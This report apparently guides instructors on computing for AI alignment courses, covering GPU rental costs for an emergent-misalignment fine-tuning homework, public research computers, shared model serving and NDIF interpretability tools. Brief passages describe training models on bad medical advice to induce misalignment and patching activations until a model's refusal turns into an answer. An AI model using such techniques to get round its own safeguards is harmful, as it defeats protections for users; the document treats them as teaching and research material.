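| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPU rental, June 2026 price | 80 runs × $1.39 | $111.20 |
| Grading | 80 runs × $1 | $80.00 |
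| Allowance for failed runs and idle machines | 50 per cent | $95.60 |
| Total | | $286.80 |

This comes to $14.34 per group, or $4.78 per student. If all 60 students did their own four runs, the total would be about $860. Groups are cheaper, but one member may end up doing all the training, so the instructor could give each student at least one run to manage.

The type of rental matters more than small differences between providers. In July 2026, Runpod charged $2.99 an hour for an A100 on its serverless plan, which starts machines when work arrives. At that price, the class would pay about $479. The same plan cost about $2.74 an hour in June 2025, so next year's class may not pay less.

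A cheaper GPU may be enough. Runpod offered a 24 GB card, the RTX A5000, for $0.27 an hour in August 2026. That is about a fifth of the A100's price, so the smaller card saves money if the job takes less than about five times as long. The class could also use a smaller model, though repeating the data can offset the savings. For *Emergent Misalignment Model (Harvard CS 2881 HW0)*, a replication of the Harvard homework, bigsnarfdude trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for seven passes over 7,049 examples of bad medical advice. At 500 tokens per example, that would take about half an hour on an A100, slightly longer than one pass over 6,000 examples with the 7-billion-parameter model.

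Grading could become the larger expense. With written reasoning, at $3 per run, the total rises to about $527. A class that gets an effect as strong as Turner and colleagues did could save most of this by grading 100 answers per model instead of 800.

Fine-tuning a closed model costs far more. SourcePulse's *emergent-misalignment by emergent-misalignment*, a summary of the original experiment's code, estimates the cost at about $32 per model through OpenAI. The estimate is old, but at that price 80 models would cost $2,560, and students still could not examine the models' internals. The money would be better spent on one closed model that the instructor fine-tunes for the whole class to question.

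### What other alignment courses provide

UC San Diego gave its students a fine-tuning service instead of a budget. According to UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025), Thinking Machines provided access to Tinker, its fine-tuning service, in autumn 2025 to partly support the homework, classroom demonstrations and student projects. Students did the weekly homework in groups of four, and the eight assignments made up 40 per cent of the grade. They did not have to rent a machine or remember to switch it off, but they relied on Thinking Machines to donate access.

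Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025) based half the grade on a research project by two or three students, but its course page mentions neither a compute budget nor credits. Students had to name their data, models and metrics in a proposal in early March, about two months before the final paper was due. An instructor could easily add a cost estimate to the proposal, so that students would find out if an experiment is too expensive while they can still change it.

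### Who pays for a forgotten machine

At $1.39 an hour, an A100 that a student forgets to shut down for thirty days costs about $1,000, more than three times the budget for the whole class exercise. Who pays depends on how the course arranges payment.

| Method | Who pays first | Who pays for a forgotten machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement | Student | Student, for anything above the course's limit |
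| Coupon for the student's own account | Course or provider | The coupon covers it first, then the student |
| University-owned account | University | University |
| Student's own card | Student | Student |

Reimbursement, Harvard's method, is simple for the staff and gives students a good reason to switch machines off. It also requires students to have a card and enough money to cover the bill until they are repaid. That may be manageable for $40, but many students cannot advance $500.

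Coupons for cloud credit spare students from paying in advance, but students are still liable for anything they spend beyond the credit. Saligrama, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Cloud Infrastructure and Scalable Application Deployment*, gave each of the 50 students in a Stanford undergraduate course a code for $200 of AWS credit. Students added the credit to their own accounts, and AWS required a credit card in case they spent more. Most stayed within the limit, partly because they worked in pairs and could use the second account if the first ran low. A few left services running after the term ended and AWS charged their cards, but the staff persuaded AWS to waive the charges.

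A $200 coupon would pay for six days of an idle A100, and the student would owe any charges after that. Saligrama and colleagues suggest that the university should own the accounts, so that it covers any overspending. Staff could then also look into a student's account to fix problems. However, they would have more administration to do, and students would lose the small benefit of keeping unused coupon credit for their own projects.

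For a required assignment, the university-owned account seems clearly best. A student who makes a beginner's mistake should lose marks at worst, and the university can limit the damage in ways that a student may not know about. Asking students to pay with their own cards without reimbursement is hard to defend unless a free alternative exists.

### Caps, shutdowns and keys

A spending cap blocks further use once a student or group reaches a set amount. In the worked exercise, a cap of $20 per group leaves some room above the expected $14.34 and limits the whole class to $400. Staff should check that the cap actually blocks use, because some billing tools only send a warning, which a student may not see in time. A cap can also stop a machine in the middle of a run, so students need to save their progress elsewhere, as they do on Colab.

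Automatic shutdown deals with machines that nobody is using. Bowie State's staff ran scripts that shut down idle machines, and they kept all the GPUs in one AWS region so that unused ones were easier to find. An idle check should measure how hard the GPU is working rather than how much memory is in use, since a notebook can keep a model loaded all night without running it. The check will miss a program stuck in a loop that keeps the GPU busy, so each machine also needs a maximum running time. Three hours would be reasonable for a one-hour exercise. The simplest safeguard is a final line in the training script that saves the results and switches the machine off.

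Stopping a rented machine may not end the charges, because its files can remain in storage. In June 2025 Runpod charged $0.10 per GB per month for storage on a running machine and $0.20 on a stopped one. A group that left 100 GB of models and activations on a stopped machine would pay $20 a month, more than its budget for the exercise. Students can avoid this charge by downloading what they need and then deleting the machine.

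Each student or group also needs a separate key, the password that a program uses to reach a paid service. Students often share code, and a key left in a public file lets anyone spend the course's money. Saligrama and colleagues mention attackers who used leaked AWS keys in late 2023 to mine cryptocurrency, costing the owners thousands of dollars. If 60 students share one key and it leaks, the staff have to cancel it for everybody and may never learn who leaked it. With separate keys, they can cancel only the leaked one. Bowie State did the equivalent on AWS by giving every student a separate access role. Separate keys also let staff see spending by group, so they can contact a group whose costs are rising before it reaches the cap.

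## The case for university clusters and national research computers

A class on a publicly funded computer doesn't get a bill, so it doesn't rely on spending caps and shutdown scripts to prevent a large one. The university or a government agency has already paid for the machine, and the course receives an allocation, which is a fixed amount of time on it. A student who forgets to switch something off wastes some of that time.

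Supporters of public research computers say these machines spare students the billing problems of commercial clouds and let other teachers reuse course materials. *The Cost of Teaching Operational ML* (Fund, Keahey and colleagues, 2025) makes both arguments, drawing on a New York University course that used a commercial cloud for only one optional assignment. They point out that some clouds require a credit card for every project, and that a student who uses up a donated credit early may be unable to finish the later assignments. They published their labs under an open-source licence, and any instructor with access to the same public machine can launch them there.

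### What NYU's course would have cost

The course, Machine Learning Systems Engineering and Operations, had 191 students in spring 2025. They learned to run machine learning as a service, including setting up machines, training on several GPUs, and deploying and monitoring the finished models. Nearly all the work ran on Chameleon, a research cloud that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds and that teachers and students can use for free. The class used 186,692 instance hours. An instance hour is one virtual or physical machine running for one hour. The weekly labs took 109,837 of these hours and the group projects took the other 76,855.

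To estimate the commercial price, Fund and colleagues found the cheapest machine on AWS and on Google Cloud that met each lab's needs. They multiplied the hours students had used by the public hourly price in July 2025 and added the charge for internet addresses. They left out lab storage, which would have cost very little, and one lab that used Raspberry Pi computers, which no commercial cloud rents out. The estimate for projects is rougher because each group needed something different.

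| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Labs, planned cost per student | $79.80 | $58.85 |
| Labs, actual use per student | $124 | $111 |
| Students above the planned cost | 75 per cent | 73 per cent |
| Labs, costliest student | $665 | $590 |
| Projects, per student | $136 | $137 |

The whole course would have cost about $250 per student, or almost $50,000 in total. The staff had based their estimate on the time a course assistant took to do each lab for the first time, plus about 50 per cent, but three-quarters of the students still exceeded it.

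### Why students went over the plan

Most of the excess came from machines that students left running. Students could start a virtual machine without a GPU whenever they liked, and it ran until somebody stopped it. Some deliberately left theirs on to avoid repeating a long setup, and others forgot to stop them. The second lab needed three machines for about five hours, but recorded use averaged about 91 hours per machine for each student.

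Students had to reserve the GPU machines in slots of two or three hours, and Chameleon shut each machine down when the slot ended. GPU use stayed close to the plan, except that some students did a one-GPU exercise on a machine with several GPUs to avoid setting up a second machine.

As a rough estimate from the published hours, virtual machines that ran past their planned time account for about 60 per cent of the gap between planned and actual lab costs on AWS, and about 90 per cent on Google Cloud. Chameleon has since introduced reservations with automatic shutdown for virtual machines too, which should remove much of this waste.

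Rented machines with a maximum running time would also have avoided most of this excess, but they could have produced a large bill if that limit failed. At NYU, the costliest student's usage would have cost more than eight times the planned amount at AWS prices, but the student owed nothing.

### Which figures carry over to alignment

The NYU course was not about alignment. Its one lecture on safeguards covered red-teaming and harmful content and had no accompanying lab. Most labs taught students to operate software services, and 96 per cent of lab hours were on machines without a GPU. An alignment class has little use for three linked machines per student, so neither the 186,692 hours nor the $250 is a sensible budget for such a class.

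The most relevant lab had students fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter model, first on one GPU and then on four. The four-GPU part took about two hours per student and would have cost each about $35 on AWS, or roughly $18 an hour for the machine. Four A100s would cost $5.56 an hour at Runpod's June 2026 price. The two prices are a year apart, but a class that shops around would probably save less by moving to a public machine than the NYU estimate suggests.

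The overrun is more useful for planning. Actual lab costs were 55 per cent above the plan on AWS and 89 per cent above it on Google Cloud. The 50 per cent allowance in the emergent misalignment budgets therefore looks a little low for a class without automatic shutdown, though it should be enough for a class with it. Students used 5,446 hours on GPU machines in about a month and a half of project work. That is about 29 hours each, a reasonable first guess for open-ended alignment projects.

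An alignment course can also use more kinds of public computer than NYU's course could. Fund and colleagues ruled out traditional research clusters because their students had to build and control whole systems. They think notebooks and clusters work well for ordinary machine learning courses, where students train and evaluate one model at a time. Most alignment exercises are closer to that kind of work.

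### How a class in the United States gets time

The quickest route is ACCESS, the programme that allocates time on NSF-funded research computers. An instructor at a US university or college, or a graduate student with a letter of support from an advisor, can lead a class project. The smallest project type, Explore, is meant partly for small classes. According to ACCESS's *Get Your First Project*, the instructor submits a short overview, a CV and the syllabus, and usually hears back by the next business day. The instructor then exchanges the project's credits for time on a specific machine, which can take up to a week to approve. The instructor also adds the students, whose accounts may take a few more days.

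ACCESS's *Project Types* lists a limit of 400,000 credits for an Explore project. Large classes can submit a one-page proposal for a Discover project, with 1.5 million credits. Either way, the class gets up to half the credits at the start and the rest after sending a progress report. The instructor must also submit a final report. The allocation lasts as long as the course, or slightly longer if the instructor gives a good reason.

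Even the first half of an Explore project's allocation, 200,000 credits, is generous for alignment work. On Jetstream2, a research cloud at Indiana University, one credit covers one unit of computing. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes a sample request that counts 32 units an hour for half an A100. If a whole A100 uses 64, the worked exercise for 60 students (80 one-hour runs, plus 50%) would take 7,680 credits.

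However, an A100 left running by mistake would use about 46,000 credits in thirty days, six times as much as the entire exercise. Five would use up the first half of the allocation and leave the class without a machine. Public computing doesn't bill the class, but the class can still run out of computing time, possibly just before a deadline. Jetstream2's *Allocation Considerations* warns instructors that students will leave machines running even when told not to, and that following up takes a lot of time. It recommends budgeting for round-the-clock use of small machines, but not of GPUs.

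The other main route is NAIRR Classroom, the teaching side of the National AI Research Resource pilot, which NSF launched in 2024 with other agencies and private companies. The pilot offers a wider choice, with company services as well as research computers. UC San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run the resource's new operations centre, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026).

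| | ACCESS Explore | NAIRR Classroom |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Instructors at US institutions | Instructors of AI-related courses, with all staff and students in the US |
| Application | Overview, CV and syllabus | Three-page description, CV, list of staff and references |
| Decision | Usually the next business day | Within three months |
| Setting up afterwards | Up to a week for the machine, a few days for accounts | One to three weeks |
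| Reports | Progress report for the second half, final report | Reports on progress |

NAIRR reviews proposals about once a month, with a soft deadline on the 15th, so a course that starts in September should apply by mid-May. Reviewers consider whether the course is ready, whether the request suits the machine and whether someone on staff can help students with technical problems. They also check the arithmetic. The sample request multiplies 150 students by 10 hours a week for two weeks to get 3,000 GPU hours. Michael and Middelkoop list the lack of such a calculation among the common failures.

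The numbers should come from a trial on the same or a similar machine. An instructor who has nowhere to run one can request a Start-Up allocation, which covers up to three months on one machine and is decided within two weeks. An alignment course fits the programme's interests fairly well. The priorities of its research side include interpretability, security and trust, and *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) lists a University of Utah project on detecting misalignment among those that received time.

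For beginners, the most convenient choice is probably PNRP Classroom, which US instructors request through NAIRR Classroom. The Prototype National Research Platform (PNRP) is a set of machines in California, Nebraska and Massachusetts. According to ACCESS's *AI EDU RCN Webinar Series* (2026), students open a notebook in their browser with the usual software installed and a GPU available. This is much like using Colab, but the hardware is far better than a free T4. ACCESS's *Prototype National Research Platform* lists 64 A100s with 80 GB each and 288 smaller A10s. Students share these machines with researchers.

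Other courses can also use Chameleon, but it takes more preparation. According to the *Instructor Guide to Teaching on Chameleon Cloud*, which accompanies the NYU labs, the instructor creates a project, sends students a link to join, and asks the help desk to raise the limits on machines, memory and internet addresses. The instructor then reserves GPU machines for the weeks before each deadline and asks Chameleon's staff to keep other users off them. Once the staff have restricted the machines, the instructor deletes the reservation so that students can book their own slots.

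### What universities allow on their own clusters

A university's own cluster, a group of linked computers that many users share, doesn't require the national application. Whether a class can use it depends heavily on local rules. Roth and Posner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany*, checked the websites of 102 German institutions that teach computer science. They found 87 clusters, only 20 of which had any documented use for teaching.

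| What a user needs | Clusters |
|---|---|
| An application tied to a research project | 49 |
| A proposal that passes peer review | 12 |
| Membership of a particular research group | 10 |
| A simple request | 9 |
| Membership of the institution (for all or part of the cluster) | 7 |

A class fits most easily into the last two rows, which cover 16 clusters. A student who wants to use one of the others for a thesis may first have to join a research project. The survey counted only what the websites mentioned, so some universities may allow more student use than their websites suggest, and it is worth an instructor asking. Only 15 of the 87 clusters consist mainly of GPUs, though others may include some.

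Some German universities provide computing for teaching. TU Darmstadt, RWTH Aachen, Mainz and TU Dresden let classes use part of their research clusters. Paderborn and Fulda give students retired machines, which are fine for learning to use a cluster but may be too old for current models. Several universities in Baden-Württemberg go further by sharing bwUniCluster 3.0 in Karlsruhe, which its operators designed partly for education. Roth and Posner warn that universities that share a cluster each give up some control over scheduling and how the machines are set up.

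In the United States, teaching is part of the job of the University of Utah's campus computing centre. Atkins and colleagues report that the centre supports 20 to 25 classes with GPUs every semester. It prepares a software environment for each class, offers notebooks and can reserve GPUs. But local support can end. Duke's *Course resources on the DCC* announced that the university would retire its teaching cluster after spring 2026. The cluster had 20 P100 GPUs with 16 GB each, so alignment students lost little in hardware, but their instructors have to find another machine.

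### One copy of the model for the whole class

Many alignment exercises do not require a GPU for each student. *Teaching LLMs at Charles University* (Helcl, Kasner and colleagues, 2024) describes a course in Prague where the whole class shared four models, each running on one GPU of the department's cluster. Students sent requests from their own computers through an API, as they would to a commercial provider, but without paying per token. About 30 of the 51 enrolled students participated actively.

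The students worked in teams of up to five and received starter code that called the models. In one assignment they turned weather data into written forecasts, and in another they translated paragraphs from 21 unidentified languages. They rewrote the prompts and changed settings such as the temperature, which controls how random each choice of token is. The staff swapped some of the models between the two assignments, so the class could try more than four.

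The arrangement saves GPU time because one GPU can serve many students at once, and each student spends most of a session reading and thinking. In a two-hour class, four shared GPUs use 8 GPU-hours, while a separate GPU for each of the 30 active students would use 60. The saving shrinks if staff leave the models loaded all week for homework, since the four GPUs then use 672 GPU-hours whether or not anybody sends a request. Fixed opening hours would reduce that total.

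An alignment instructor could copy this setup almost unchanged. One of the Czech assignments included both Mistral 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct, which was trained further to follow instructions. A class could send the same harmful requests to both and see what the extra training changed. For emergent misalignment, the instructor could fine-tune one model in advance and load it next to the original. Students would then spend their time writing questions and grading the answers, but they would not train a model themselves and could not compare training runs with different random seeds.

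Helcl and colleagues expect the same setup to work for a few hundred active students, though they had tested it with only about 30. They think they would run short of teaching assistants before GPUs. Long answers and heavy use on the night before a deadline would put much more load on four GPUs than a supervised session does.

The National Research Platform, the wider network that includes PNRP, offers something similar to many US universities. UW–Madison's *National Research Platform (NRP)* lists ten open-weight models that researchers and educators can call for free, including one with a trillion parameters. The platform limits each user's simultaneous requests to 16 for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2 for the largest model. A class could use one of these models to judge its emergent misalignment answers and save the $80 it would otherwise spend on grading. If all 20 groups sent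 16 requests at a time, the service would receive 320 at once, so the instructor should follow the platform's *Fair Use Policy* and arrange heavy use with the administrators in advance.

According to UW–Madison, the service may store answers and return the same one when somebody repeats a prompt. A student who asks one question 50 times to measure how often a model misbehaves could then get 50 copies of a single answer. Adding a different random string to each request, in a field called the cache salt, should prevent this, but students should check that their answers vary before they calculate any rates. The service also bans student records, so staff cannot use it to mark work that identifies the student.

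These services return only text, so students who want to probe or patch a large model need a different service, such as the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs on a national research computer.

### Queues, batch jobs and staff time

Students share public machines with researchers and tend to want GPUs at the same time, on the evening before a deadline, so critics usually raise waiting times first. To deal with this, NYU reserved GPUs for a week at a time and had students book short slots. The *Instructor Guide to Teaching on Chameleon Cloud* also suggests assigning different days to students with odd and even ID numbers, and warning everyone that the machines cannot serve the whole class in the last few hours before a deadline.

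Reserving one A100 makes the queue manageable for an exercise of ordinary size, as long as the groups spread out their runs. The 80 runs of the worked exercise need 80 hours on that GPU, and a week has 112 hours even if nobody works between midnight and eight in the morning. Without a reservation, an instructor cannot promise students that they will finish on time, and should probably not set a graded exercise on the machine.

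Large classes bring other problems. Fund, Zadok and colleagues report in *Leveraging Chameleon Cloud for Hands-On Learning in Systems and Data Courses* that the NYU class used up the internet addresses on a shared network. A software site also temporarily blocked the students' downloads because so many came from one address. The staff had to write separate versions of some labs for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs because there weren't enough of either for everyone. This weakens the claim that public materials run anywhere, since a lab written for one GPU may need changes on another. Alignment students could run into the download problem too, because sixty copies of a 14 GB model come to 840 GB. It would be better for the instructor to put one copy on a shared disk.

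Batch scheduling is a more serious difficulty for beginners. On a traditional cluster, a student writes a script, submits it to a queue and reads the output when the job has finished. The student may wait an hour to discover a typing error. Roth and Posner cite a case study at Rutgers University in which a first-time user spent most of the effort on learning to operate the cluster. Queues disrupt interpretability exercises most, because students look at one result before they decide what to try next.

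Many centres now offer notebooks for this reason. University of Pittsburgh students can request a GPU from a web page (Pitt's *JupyterHub on the Teach Cluster*), and the Ohio Supercomputer Center sets up a separate notebook environment for each class (OSC's *Classroom Project Resource Guide*). Instructors should ask how much GPU memory each notebook gets. ACCESS's *Purdue Anvil Notebook* gives a typical range of 1 to 4 GB on Purdue University's national notebook service. That is enough to study GPT-2 small but not to run an 8-billion-parameter model, even at 4 bits. Students with larger models have to use the batch queue.

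Notebooks also tend to leave GPUs idle, which the operators of some public machines do not allow. The National Research Platform requires users to keep a GPU more than 40 per cent busy and can ban people who break its rules. Beginners will not keep a GPU that busy while debugging, so a sensible compromise is to have students debug on a small model in a notebook and then submit the full training run as a batch job. Fine-tuning works well as a batch job because nobody needs to watch it.

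Staff time is the remaining drawback, and the hardest to avoid. NYU's course had weekly office hours with the instructor and two assistants, and its online forum received more than 3,000 posts in one term. Many of the problems students ran into were useful to them because they were there to learn about infrastructure, and almost all the students rated this way of working as valuable in the course evaluation. In an alignment course, the same problems mostly take time away from the subject.

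Outside technical help is limited. NAIRR expects the instructor or an assistant to answer students' technical questions first, and NYU's computing team supports instructors and assistants but not individual students. The University of Oklahoma Libraries offers a portal to the National Research Platform "as is" and has posted a notice of a service disruption on it. The national platform itself doesn't guarantee any level of service.

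If an assistant earns $25 an hour and spends 20 hours on the application, the trial runs and students' account problems, the labor costs $500. Renting GPUs and paying for grading in the 60-student exercise costs about $287, so a course with a single exercise of this kind should probably rent. Applying makes more sense for a course with several GPU labs and open-ended projects, particularly if the instructor can reuse the materials and the machine the following year.

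## The case for shared remote access to model internals

Staff spend much of that time getting a model to run at all. An interpretability class can skip this step by using the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which David Bau's group at Northeastern University built with money from the US National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps large open-weight models loaded on a research computer and lets many people examine and change the models' internals at the same time, free of charge. Students write experiments with NNsight, the group's Python library, and send them over the internet, so a laptop without a GPU is enough.

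Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) argue in *NNsight and NDIF* that commercial APIs and open-weight models each limit research on large models. Commercial APIs spread the cost of a large model over many customers but return only its outputs. Open-weight models expose their internals, but few labs can run the largest ones, and the group suspects that this is one reason why so many interpretability papers in its survey studied much weaker models. Even a lab with enough GPUs must write code to split the model among them, and that code gets mixed in with the code for the experiment.

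Rental prices support the point about cost. Llama 3.1 70B needs 140 GB of GPU memory at 16 bits, so it just fits on two 80 GB A100s, which rent for $2.78 an hour at Runpod's June 2026 price. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB, so a class would need two machines with eight A100s each, for a total of about $22 an hour. If 20 groups each used their own copy for ten hours, the class would pay $556 for the smaller model and about $4,450 for the larger one.

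Most of that money would pay for GPUs while they sit idle. A shared copy of the 70-billion-parameter model avoids this, as it did in the Prague course. It takes up 140 GB of GPU memory, compared with 2,800 GB for twenty separate copies. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare NDIF to the instruments and facilities that scientists in other fields pay for together.

### How a request works

The following program uses the logit lens to find which token Llama 3.1 8B would predict after "Miles Davis plays the" if it stopped at layer 30 (counting from 0), the second-to-last layer.

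```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

model = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")

with model.trace("Miles Davis plays the", remote=True):
    h = model.model.layers[30].output[0]
    scores = model.lm_head(model.model.norm(h))
    best = scores[..., -1, :].argmax(dim=-1).save()

print(model.tokenizer.decode(best))
```

The line that begins with "model =" downloads the model's structure, without its parameters, from Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open-weight models. Some developers make users accept a licence there before downloading. A student who has not accepted the licence cannot download the structure, which is needed to send a request, so NDIF does not need a separate licence check.

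The indented lines look like ordinary PyTorch, but NNsight records them instead of letting Python run them right away. At this point h stands for an array of activations that doesn't exist yet, so a student who tries to print it will see no numbers, which confuses most beginners at least once. NNsight can work out the shape of each array in advance, so it can catch some mistakes before anything leaves the laptop.

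At the end of the indented block, NNsight has a complete list of the student's operations and the places where they connect to the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this an intervention graph. Some connections carry a value out of the model into the student's calculation, as the first indented line does. Others carry a value back in to replace what the model computed. The student's operations and the model's must not form a loop when combined. A student can therefore use activations from layer 10 to change layer 20, but not the reverse in the same run, because layer 10 has already run by then.

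NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as text, and NDIF forwards it to the machine that holds the model. If the model is very large, each GPU stores a slice of the parameters and receives the whole graph. The server runs the prompt through the model and performs the student's operations at the recorded points. The changes apply only to that run, so the next student to use the same copy gets the original model.

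Finally, NNsight downloads the values that the student marked with .save() and discards the rest. In this program, the only saved value is the ID of one token.

The graph makes it safe for users to share one copy of a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe Petals and Anthropic's internal tool Garçon as the closest earlier systems. Garçon lets researchers run any code inside a model, so one user's code could interfere with another's, and each user therefore needs a separate copy.

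A request may take only a fraction of a second to run, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, which addresses the main complaint about batch queues. Students can also delete "remote=True" and run the same program on their own GPU, which lets them test an experiment on a small model first. Instructors should keep the same version of the library all term, because software numbered below 1.0 often changes in ways that break older notebooks, and the library had reached only 0.8.4 by June 2026, according to NDIF's *nnsight*.

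### Reading a prediction and then changing it

The logit lens needs only one extra multiplication. A model normally turns its last layer's activations into a score for each token by multiplying them by a matrix, W. The lens multiplies an earlier layer's activations, x, by the same matrix. The product Wx gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. (The program above also applies the model's final normalization step, which rescales the activations first.)

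Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a model uses the information in a layer, which neither a probe nor the lens can show. Northeastern University's *Week 5*, a lesson on finding the parts of a model that cause a behaviour, explains it with the prompts "The capital of France is", which leads to Paris, and "The capital of Germany is", which leads to Berlin. The student runs the model on the France prompt, saves the activations at one layer and token, and writes them into the same place during a run on the Germany prompt. If the model now answers Paris, those activations carry enough information about the country to determine the answer.

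The two prompts should differ as little as possible. Replacing "Germany" with "the United States of America" would shift every later token, and the student would then copy activations into the wrong positions.

The student repeats the patch at every layer and token position to find out where the information is. For a 6-token prompt, that takes 192 patched runs on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and 480 on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. A faster method multiplies the difference between the two prompts' activations by the gradient to estimate how much each patch would change the answer. It covers every position in about three passes through the model, but the estimate can be wrong, so students should still test the most promising positions with real patches.

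An alignment class could use the same procedure to study refusals. Students would pair a harmful request with a harmless one of the same length and patch activations between them until the model's first word changed from a refusal to an answer. For each patch, the server could return a single number, the difference between the scores of the two possible first words.

### How much data comes back

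What students save makes a great difference to how long they wait. The table assumes 2 bytes per activation.

| Model | Layers | Activations per layer per token | One layer, one 100-token prompt | All layers, one 100-token prompt | All layers, 1,000 such prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.8 MB | 26 MB | 26 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 1.6 MB | 131 MB | 131 GB |
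| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 3.3 MB | 413 MB | 413 GB |

On a connection that carries 60 MB per second, 26 GB takes about seven minutes and 413 GB takes nearly two hours. Saving only one layer reduces these times to 14 seconds and just under a minute. Few home connections are that fast, and everyone in a classroom shares its wireless network.

The logit lens can also lead to unexpectedly large downloads. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the scores at one position take up roughly 31 times as much space as the 8-billion-parameter model's activations. A student who saves all the scores for every layer and position of a single 100-token prompt downloads about 820 MB. If the server first picks the highest-scoring token at each position, as the program above does, the download shrinks to about 26 kB.

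Probing benefits most from this arrangement. Even for the 405-billion-parameter model, one layer's last-token activations for 10,000 prompts take up only about 330 MB. A student can download that quickly, although the model itself would not fit on any computer the university is likely to lend.

### Speed against a cluster and against Petals

In speed tests published at ICLR 2025, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues first ran NNsight on a cluster machine with four H100 GPUs, without NDIF. Loading Llama 3.1 8B took about 6 seconds, and patching a batch of 32 sentences took a third of a second. The baukit and pyvene libraries were about as fast at both. TransformerLens, a popular choice in interpretability courses, patched just as quickly but took about 21 seconds to load the model, probably because it converts every model to a standard format.

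They then compared the cluster with NDIF on the OPT family, whose models range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On the cluster, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. On NDIF it was negligible, because the model was already in memory. Sending the request over the network added roughly the same delay to the patching for every model size. Overall, NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

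A student who loads a model once and works with it all afternoon saves much less time than that comparison suggests. The saving is meaningful for someone who runs one short experiment, or whose cluster session ends every two hours. Students have little reason to use NDIF for a small model that already fits in a free notebook.

The other comparison was with Petals, which also lets people share a large model. It splits the layers among volunteers' computers, and each computer passes its activations to the next. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran both systems privately on the same machine, with one 48 GB A6000 GPU and a connection of about 60 MB per second. The two systems were about equally fast at ordinary requests, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. Petals had to send the activations to the user's computer to be changed and then sent back, while NDIF changed them on the server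 and returned only the final measurement.

These results are convincing for single jobs, which is all the tests timed. Petals was mainly designed for ordinary requests, so anyone who built it would expect the difference. But none of the tests measured queueing, and an instructor mostly needs to know what happens when sixty students submit jobs at once.

### What NDIF hosts and who may use it

NDIF runs on part of Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois's NCSA. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. An H200 has 141 GB of memory (NCSA, *Delta*) and an A40 has 48 GB (NCSA, *Delta Hardware and Network*), so the large machine has 1,128 GB of GPU memory and each small one has 192 GB.

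| Model | Memory for parameters | NDIF's label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 140 GB | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | Warm |
| DeepSeek R1 (671 billion) | 671 GB at 8 bits | Warm |

"Hot" presumably means that the model is ready for requests, and "warm" that NDIF has to load it into the GPUs first. This fits with the fact that the two largest models together need more memory than the large machine has. If one class wants Llama 405B on the same afternoon that another group wants DeepSeek R1, one of them will have to wait.

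The list also changes. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* shows Llama 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF also offers to load other models on demand. Its *Get Started* page points to a status page with the full list. An instructor should check that page when writing an exercise and again on the morning of the class.

Users sign up for a free API key. NDIF limits its publicly funded computers to people in education or research who have a US affiliation or collaborator. This is unfair to classes outside the US, although anyone may run NNsight on their own hardware.

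### The Neural Mechanics course

Bau's group uses NDIF in its own teaching. Its graduate course Neural Mechanics ran in spring 2026 (Northeastern University, 2026). Each team had at least one computer science or machine learning student, a PhD student from another field and a mentor from Bau's lab, and tried to write a publishable paper on how language models represent a concept from that other field. Each week the class learned a method, such as the logit lens, steering (adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour), patching or probes, and the teams usually presented what they had found with it two days later. An alignment course on model internals would teach most of the same methods, although Neural Mechanics was not itself an alignment course.

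The setup took a few minutes. In *Neural Mechanics Week 1*, the slides for 13 January, Bau (2026) asks students to open Colab on their laptops and add two keys to its Secrets panel, one for Hugging Face and one for NDIF. Colab keeps these keys outside the notebook, so students can share their code without giving away access. The notebook then runs on Colab's free CPUs while NDIF supplies the GPU, so the limits on free GPU time that shape many other courses do not matter.

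Students could also start without code. In October 2025, NDIF (2025) opened a public beta of Workbench, a web page where a student chooses a model, types a prompt and sees a grid with one square for each token at each layer. Each square shows the token that the logit lens decodes there, and darker squares mean higher probability. Bau demonstrated it with Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt about Miles Davis. After the final word, the top token was "Miles" from layer 23 to layer 29, "horn" at layer 30, and "trumpet" only at layer 31, the last layer.

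The main exercise in Northeastern University's *Week 1* reproduces a 2024 finding by Wendler and colleagues. Students ask a model to translate a French word into Chinese and check which language the middle layers decode to. Often it is English, which appears nowhere in the prompt. In Bau's example, which used the French word "fleur", the Chinese word for flower appeared at layer 28 and the English word returned at layer 29.

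The course then has students challenge the conclusion that the model translates by way of English. The matrix that turns activations into tokens comes from training on mostly English text, so it might produce English words from almost any activations. The way the model splits words into tokens might also create the pattern. Even if the English words are there, the later layers may not use them. Students have to design a controlled experiment that could tell these explanations apart.

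One control would be to apply the lens to activations from prompts unrelated to translation and count how often English appears. If the rate is just as high, the original result means little. A stronger test would be patching, in which students take the middle-layer activations from a prompt about a flower and insert them into a prompt for the Chinese word for "cloud". If the model then writes the Chinese word for "flower", it uses those activations to determine the meaning of its answer, though this still would not prove that the meaning is stored in English. Alignment students need the habit of testing their interpretations this way because they could be just as overconfident about a probe that appears to detect deception.

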